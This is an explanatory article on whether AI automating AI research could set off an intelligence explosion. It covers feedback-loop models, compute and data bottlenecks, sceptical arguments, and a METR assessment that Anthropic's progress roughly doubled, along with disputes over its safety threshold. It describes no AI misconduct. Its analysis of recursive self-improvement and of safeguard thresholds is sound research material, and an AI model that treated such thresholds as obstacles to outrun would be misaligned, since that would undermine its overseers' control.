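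Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that an intelligence explosion could in principle happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of both kinds of research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those are or how much they would slow progress.

Revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more money, which the company can spend on chips and data to improve its AI further. This is already happening, although AI companies still finance much of their spending with outside investment. Like the other loops that depend on hardware, this one is slower than the software loop.

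Separate companies can also form a loop through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold together even when none would alone. Measurements from inside one company, like those Cunningham and colleagues ask for, could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

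### How an explosion would unfold

In the growth equation, progress is continuous, and every improvement immediately helps to make the next one. In practice, an improvement helps only once a new system is in use. Ord calls the time between rounds of improvement the generation time and shows that it largely determines the shape of an explosion.

Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before. A system that starts at 10 reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after 18 months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. To reach infinity, the generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that they add up to a finite total. Chalmers's series meets this condition because each step takes half as long as the last.

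Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Improving only the fast parts would soon stop helping. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress is exponential again but much faster, until it levels off as AI approaches some limit.

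A speedup in research could be dangerous even if research never accelerated again. Ord points out that research going ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves at levels AI has not yet reached.

Burtsev also includes a delay, and describes the feedback with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

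*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. The length of a cycle limits how fast this growth can happen. With *R* at 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a small lead can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers there are. With *R* at 1.1, it grows by at most a tenth, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

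Burtsev ran the model with feedback of different strengths. He assumed a delay of six months and set the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Superintelligence here means AI that does much better than AGI on the same tests.

| Feedback | Is *R* ever above 1? | Time until AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24 years | 72 years |
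| Weak | No | 21 years | 53 years |
| Moderate | Briefly, well before AGI | 13 years | 12 years |
| Strong | For part of the way | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| Very strong | Until after superintelligence | 4.5 years | about 5 months |

The pattern in these results is more informative than the dates, which are not forecasts because nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. Even feedback too weak to cross the threshold brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and a brief crossing brings it decades closer. In every run, *R* eventually falls below 1 as progress gets harder, although Burtsev notes that a new scientific idea could open up more room for improvement and start the process again.

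### Where the threshold falls

None of these models sets the threshold at replacing programmers. Eth and Davidson set it at an AI system that can fully automate AI R&D, which they call ASARA. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists developing, testing and refining new systems among its tasks. Such a system would be an automated AI researcher, so the threshold comes after an automated coder. The tenfold-pace calculation also starts from full automation.

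Burtsev, like Cunningham and colleagues, ties the threshold to the strength of the feedback, and says it need not come at any particular level of capability. A company could cross it while still employing programmers, if AI made them productive enough and their reviews didn't hold up the work. It could also replace all its programmers without crossing the threshold.

If coding has half the weight in research, and AI does all the coding while people do the rest, then *s* in the formula for partial automation is ½. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, which is higher than all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If *r* is 1.4, roughly the average that Chan and colleagues used, coding would need about 72% of the weight for progress to accelerate.

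Even that may be too generous, because the formula lets extra code make up for any shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute for choosing experiments and interpreting results, extra code will help less as code becomes plentiful. The feedback would then be strongest while AI was still taking over programming, and would weaken once more code hardly helped. In that case, AI would replace the last programmer near the end of a growth spurt, unless it had by then begun to take over the researchers' work as well.

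## What could hold the feedback loop back

The growth equation leaves out everything research needs except researchers. A company with millions of AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, data for training and time for long training runs, and some tasks might still need people. If any of these stays scarce, research could speed up at first and then stall. Computing power is the most studied of these limits, and the results conflict.

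### Compute for experiments

Suppose that a company's research staff grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same. The staff can think harder before each experiment, design smaller ones and stop failures early. How far this makes up for the missing chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If labour *L* and compute *K* start at 1 with equal weight, the usual equation is

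research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips can raise output only up to a limit. The table shows how many times faster research could go with the same chips.

| σ | With 1,000 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |

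Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and equipment is 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research because they come from places where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, not a thousandfold. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise to use the workers they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks. Davidson thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply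 the effective compute for training by 100,000 in under a year.

The equation also limits the gains from adding compute: with σ at 0.7, extra compute could make a fixed staff at most six times as productive. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown at most ten-thousand-fold. If σ were that low, companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute.

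### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that period, and the higher σ is, the more a company should increase its compute per employee in response. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and whether progress accelerates depends on *r*.

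They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, not just compute in general. Those runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

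The two answers differ because companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were using it in place of staff. But if they needed near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, it suggests that they couldn't do without them. In that case, progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

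Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed that every company used a third of its training compute for research each year, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, and to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020. Neither figure is clearly different from 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

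Even if σ is exactly 1, a fixed supply of chips weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending, which implies that labour contributes only a third of research output. They would therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three. The central values of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows over time.

Davidson answers that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so neither holds the other back. This argument fails if experiments have to use models nearly as capable as the company's best. More efficient software makes small and large runs more powerful in the same proportion, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments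 than before. The dispute is therefore largely about how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work at full size.

### Learning from small experiments

If a run with a thousandth of the compute gives the right answer, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu include such a factor in their model, but a fixed factor doesn't change their conclusion because it increases the number of experiments only once. To change the conclusion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

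The best evidence that algorithms could keep improving despite limited compute for experiments is historical. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

But part of that steady improvement may have come from the growth in compute. Earlier research estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible by removing them from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the inventions they tested made small models only about eight times as efficient. Adding published estimates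 for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times.

Two inventions that help more at larger scale could explain most of the difference. The first is the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The second is Chinchilla, the 2022 rule that model size and training data should grow equally as compute increases. It added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two inventions account for 88% of the 3,360-fold progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

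A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, but not by how much. It might not have revealed the Chinchilla rule at all. That rule corrected one from 2020, which was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. At those sizes, the two rules worked about equally well.

These results also cast doubt on past measurements of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models, all with the same modern design. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, which falls further behind as compute grows, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A company with fixed compute would lose this kind of progress, which is one reason past estimates of *r* may be too high for it. It could still benefit from an invention as important as the transformer, and it already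 has enough chips to gain a lot from one.

This study extrapolates far beyond the models it tested. The largest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than frontier models. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out the training of models to reason at length, which by one estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. It is good evidence that some important ideas look modest in small tests, but weaker evidence about how many future ideas will.

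### Data

Language models learn most of what they know from text people have written. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People can also write examples for a model to copy, but they will struggle to demonstrate work beyond their own ability.

The main reply to concerns about a data shortage is that models can produce their own training material when there is a way to check it, as they already do in mathematics and programming. Work in AI research can also be checked quickly, whereas biology often needs slow laboratory experiments. A shortage of biological data would therefore limit what the resulting systems could do in medicine, but it need not stop them from improving AI.

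Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the data shortage affects AI research too. He told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that a lack of data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because a system needs data to master research. The article lists skills that take real-world experience, including experiment design, research taste and the coordination of dozens of parallel projects. Davidson, interviewed for the same article, expects companies to buy their way out of the shortage.

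Money can buy many examples at once, but it can't make each one much faster to produce. A record of how a six-month research project turned out takes six months to produce, unless AI can do such projects faster. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues support Reed on this point, because the agents could program well but abandoned ideas after experiments too small to judge them. Ord also warns that, even with unlimited compute, performance may level off wherever results can't be checked automatically.

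Nobody knows how much past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, in which case a data shortage matters less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though a tenfold gain has been claimed for a newer collection. If better data turned out to be the main source of progress, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely.

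### Training runs that take months

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding AI researchers doesn't shorten it. In the calculation where progress reaches a tenfold pace 17 months after full automation, software has to become about 370 times as efficient. Only five three-month runs fit in that time, so if improvements arrived only with new models, each model would have to be more than three times as efficient as the one before.

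One way round this is to keep improving the same model after its main training run, which can be quick. Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to prepare safety training for a stronger model, and the agents in PostTrainBench had ten hours to improve a small one. But neither test shows that a company can get several generations' worth of progress from one main run.

The other way is to shorten the training runs. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. However, a company that doubles its efficiency has to choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better model in the same time. Despite years of such gains, the largest runs still last months. Whitfill and Wu mention that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of a language model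 by 1%. That would save less than a day on a three-month run, though later systems may do better. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Tasks that only people can do

If a few research tasks resist automation, the speed at which people do them limits the overall pace of research. Progress could still accelerate, because better AI may keep reducing the number of such tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case in which each 1% improvement in technology lets a given amount of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

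Suppose that AI labour is plentiful but cannot replace human work on the remaining tasks. When the number of these tasks halves, people have twice as much time for each, and research goes twice as fast. If every doubling of software efficiency halves the number of human tasks, research effort doubles each time, just as it would with full automation. Progress then accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, even though people are still needed. If each doubling removes only 29% of the human tasks, research effort grows by a factor of 1.4, and *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

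How fast the human share shrinks therefore matters more than whether it reaches zero, but no one has good data on these tasks yet. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If AI takes over human tasks only by running many more trials, it could remove the human bottleneck but worsen the compute shortage.

### Whether intelligence can explode at all

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies were. The company researchers know more about the newest systems but also have more to gain if people believe in those systems.

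François Chollet, an AI researcher, wrote one of the best-known criticisms, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). His two main arguments run roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve particular kinds of problem in a particular environment, and what a mind can do depends on its body, tools and culture as well as its brain.
2. Improving the brain alone therefore soon stops helping, because the environment becomes the limit.
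3. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the effort put into it grew exponentially.
4. A self-improving AI should meet the same resistance, so its intelligence should not explode.

Yudkowsky replied in the same year that a difference in brains has made humans far more capable than chimpanzees in almost every environment. The growth equation suggests an answer to the argument from science. Discoveries have given scientists better tools but haven't directly produced more scientists, whereas better software lets a company run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The steady pace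 of human science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but not of what happens when each advance also adds researchers.

Recent results weaken Chollet's first premise, because closely related models have now rewritten a large program, found faults in a company's computers and devised new training methods. His second premise has held up better. The agents beat experienced researchers when their environment gave them a score every half hour, and wrote poor papers when it didn't.

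In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would have to last a long time, even as ideas get harder to find, the slowest steps hold up the rest and physical resources run short. Exponential growth in computing power, he adds, has often brought only steady improvement, for example in chess programs. He concludes that the claim needs very strong evidence, and that the arguments of Chalmers and others don't provide it.

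Ord's work contains a good reply to the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady improvement in rating points is therefore exponential improvement in odds, and nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. This removes an argument against an explosion but doesn't provide one in favour. It also means that a rising benchmark curve can't prove that intelligence is accelerating.

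Estimates of *r* above 1 only partly address Thorstad's point about ideas, since they come from the same uncertain data. His other objections remain open, and the agents that stopped finding easy improvements to NanoGPT are a small example of what he describes. But an intelligence explosion in the weaker sense, where years of progress happen in months, requires acceleration to last for only a few doublings. Premise 3 could therefore hold for long enough to matter even if Thorstad is right about the long run.

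Sceptics also argue that AI is getting better at many things at once without becoming superhuman at any of them. *State of play of AI progress*, from Interconnects, predicts that AI will become far better than people at writing code and finding bugs, but that software development as a whole will stay under much the same constraints. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a training program, far more than a skilled researcher achieves in a day, is evidence against the claim that AI is not becoming superhuman at anything. The modest rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found is consistent with the prediction that software development will remain constrained.

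### Slow adoption and the limits of language models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that after a method is invented, people still have to build products with it, learn where it fails and reorganise their work before it has its full effect. These steps can go only as fast as institutions change, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Much of the knowledge needed to improve a technology also comes only from using it. They conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if progress in the laboratory is fast.

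Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the feedback loop than to its predicted consequences. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The rapid rise in AI-written code at Anthropic shows that adoption inside such companies can be quick, but it is weak evidence of how quickly other employers will follow. If some research skills can be learned only through long experience, the point about learning from use applies inside AI companies too.

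Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, objects to language models in particular. They write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model makes one mistake per thousand tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun also thinks that text contains too little about how the physical world works, and that a system without this knowledge cannot plan well. He concludes that making language models larger will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that AI needs a different design.

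The formula holds only if mistakes are permanent. To have an even chance of finishing a research task of 500,000 tokens, about a day's work for a person, a model could make at most about one fatal mistake per 700,000 tokens. Agents that test their work can fix most ordinary mistakes before they become fatal, as one agent did in PostTrainBench. The growth of time horizons from minutes to many hours is strong evidence against the pessimistic reading of the formula. But programming results barely test whether language models understand the physical world.

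Even if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a new design, language models might help researchers find it. But that would take the kind of open-ended research they have done worst at so far. If they can't do it, the feedback loop could make language models much cheaper and more reliable, then level off at the limits of their current design.

### An experiment on compute

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because they think more theory and more statistics on old data will add little. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers, perhaps giving some teams a hundred times as much as others of equal skill, and compare how many software improvements they find. With AI agents, the company could also randomly vary the number of researchers on each team, which would show directly how well extra researchers make up for a lack of compute.

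It would then have to test the teams' best ideas in much larger models, because an improvement that works only in small ones doesn't count. These larger tests are the expensive part. Ho and Whitfill note that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. They also don't expect experiments to settle every question about an explosion.

To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the company would have to repeat the test as its largest models grew, each time finding the smallest experiment that still identified the ideas that worked at full size. If that experiment stayed the same size while the largest runs grew tenfold, compute would be much less of an obstacle than the second estimate implies. If it had to grow tenfold too, adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon achieve very little.

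## How near the threshold is

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its researchers were using AI. Cunningham and colleagues had found that in 2025 the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The new assessment is the best evidence so far of how much stronger that feedback has become, but most of its data is not public.

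### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mainly to analyse the data.

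In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for each kind of training, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and records of which staff made which improvements. Companies normally keep such data secret. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes all three as better than any model the public has seen.

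METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that most of the METR staff on the project reached this view, though they still disagreed about a good deal. They had reasons to expect a smaller effect, since ideas get harder to find and much past progress came from larger training runs. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input.

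### Where the 1.9 comes from

The public part of METR's case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models therefore don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough models in between have taken both kinds.

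METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this index before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before)

The estimated acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the method with a hypothetical company whose yearly gain rose from 15 points to 30, an acceleration of 2. At 1.9, its yearly gain would have risen to 28.5 points, or nearly two years of its earlier progress in one.

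The interval is wide because the later period covers only about a year and a few models. It is valid only if METR analysed the data in the right way. With other reasonable choices, such as different benchmarks or statistical methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around 2.

Anthropic's published estimates rose as it added newer models. In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and its later documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a figure higher than 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi points out that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models are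 hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

The index has no natural unit, so a steady gain in points could correspond to either steady or exponential growth in what a model can do, as with chess ratings. The 1.9 figure shows that Anthropic's models are moving up this scale faster than before, but not that the company's research takes half the time or that its models have become twice as useful.

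### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute, but it had already been increasing its compute before October 2025. Other explanations include hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, these may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that it had a smaller role in late 2025.

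Taken literally, these figures mean that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and that without the additional help from AI it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast. But its researchers already used AI before October 2025, so the comparison leaves out whatever AI was contributing by then.

The timing fits METR's explanation, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to program for hours on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying many ideas also worked for the agents in Anthropic's experiments on scored research tasks. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

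Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

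An earlier Anthropic survey had the same problem. When the company reported in April that its staff felt four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the question had been worded and how long people had spent answering it. METR's trial in early 2025 is another reason for doubt, because developers in it felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

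However, a twelvefold gain for individuals would be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if people do half their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they finish all of it only 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a similar figure from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge per day. He argued that if each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him, and much of the extra code probably adds little.

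Even if METR is right about the doubling, the acceleration may not continue, because better tools could have raised research to a new, steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself only if each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%, or about 7% on more favourable assumptions. A doubling over the 16 points they studied gives only about 4% per point. But if researchers partly duplicate one another's work, a doubling of progress requires productivity to more than double. With λ at ½, productivity must quadruple, which gives 9% per point. METR's result is therefore compatible with feedback above or below the threshold.

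METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a lack of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress within 12 months. This matters for the dispute about compute because, in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, additional research labour achieves nothing without more experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If that were right, AI labour could have caused most of a doubling only if Anthropic had also found a way to run many more such experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the details from the public version, so outsiders can't use them to choose between the two estimates.

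### Reasons to doubt the figure

Two of the main objections concern the way the 1.9 is calculated. The invented company shows how each would lower the figure:

| | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 15 | 28.5 | 1.9 |
| The earlier rate was too low a standard | 20 | 28.5 | 1.4 |
| 7.5 of the later points were a one-time jump | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |

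The second row shows the result if Anthropic's past progress is a poor baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic was behind its rivals and has been catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Its earlier progress may also have been greater than its scores showed.

METR's other explanation is that rivals tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores overstate the models' ability. If Anthropic overtook such a rival with a less tuned model, the best score would rise by less than real ability did, and the industry's acceleration would look too small. Outsiders can partly check this with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced.

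Combined data from several companies can also mislead in the opposite direction. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used revenue as a rough measure of how useful AI had become. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even with neither company accelerating. For the whole industry to accelerate, Anthropic would have to keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total.

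The philosopher Toby Ord raised the objection in the third row of the table. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds an acceleration of about 1.4. METR's finding that compute did not grow faster doesn't fully resolve his objection. A company can increase its compute at a steady average rate but in large steps, and one of those steps may fall within the year METR measured.

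Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the benchmark scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion. They are just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and METR says the evidence it had to leave out made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply, but readers can't check it. New models will provide a better test. The invented company will gain about 21 points next year if Ord is right and about 28.5 if METR is right, or more than that if the feedback is still getting stronger.

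Readers have to rely on METR's judgment because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

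thezvi writes that METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the missing evidence isn't conclusive. METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

Even if the 1.9 figure is correct, it might be a poor guide to ordinary work, because the index uses tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work. He looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time inside the company. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's time horizons had predicted, and he finds that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

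Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. His result and METR's can both be right, since an AI might improve twice as fast on clearly specified tasks while remaining unreliable on messy ones. The index is a better guide to the feedback loop the more AI research consists of small, measurable improvements.

The index can also understate progress. METR's example is mathematics, where the rise in scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once models answer nearly all the questions on a test, the score has little room to rise.

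The objections make 1.9 uncertain, but most of them would still leave some acceleration. Ord's estimate and the estimate for all developers are both 1.4, within the range METR said would not surprise it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold for stronger safeguards at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

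Whether Anthropic had reached this point was already in dispute before METR's assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

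In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be very informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

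Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

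No current method can distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company can say it is probably just below the threshold, while a critic can use the same evidence to say it may be well above. A numerical threshold works as a commitment only if the company also decides in advance what to do when its estimate is this close.

The result also depends on what counts as normal progress. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, whereas Benzinga's wording compares it with what Anthropic would achieve without AI. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, the effect is smaller than 1.9. But research would presumably have slowed without AI as ideas got harder to find, and AI was already helping before October 2025, both of which make the effect larger. A company could therefore reach the threshold by one comparison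 but not the other.

METR's Cotra thought, from her own reading of the assessment and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said the same in its latest filing for its planned share offering, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Its only stated response is that it is evaluating the implications.

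The filing adds weak evidence about the true figure, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks and a claim of rapid progress may attract buyers. The filing matters because Anthropic can no longer use its own estimate as a reason to delay the safeguards. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish had promised that within weeks the company would publish an analysis of its pace, including its position under the policy.

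### What the forecasts date

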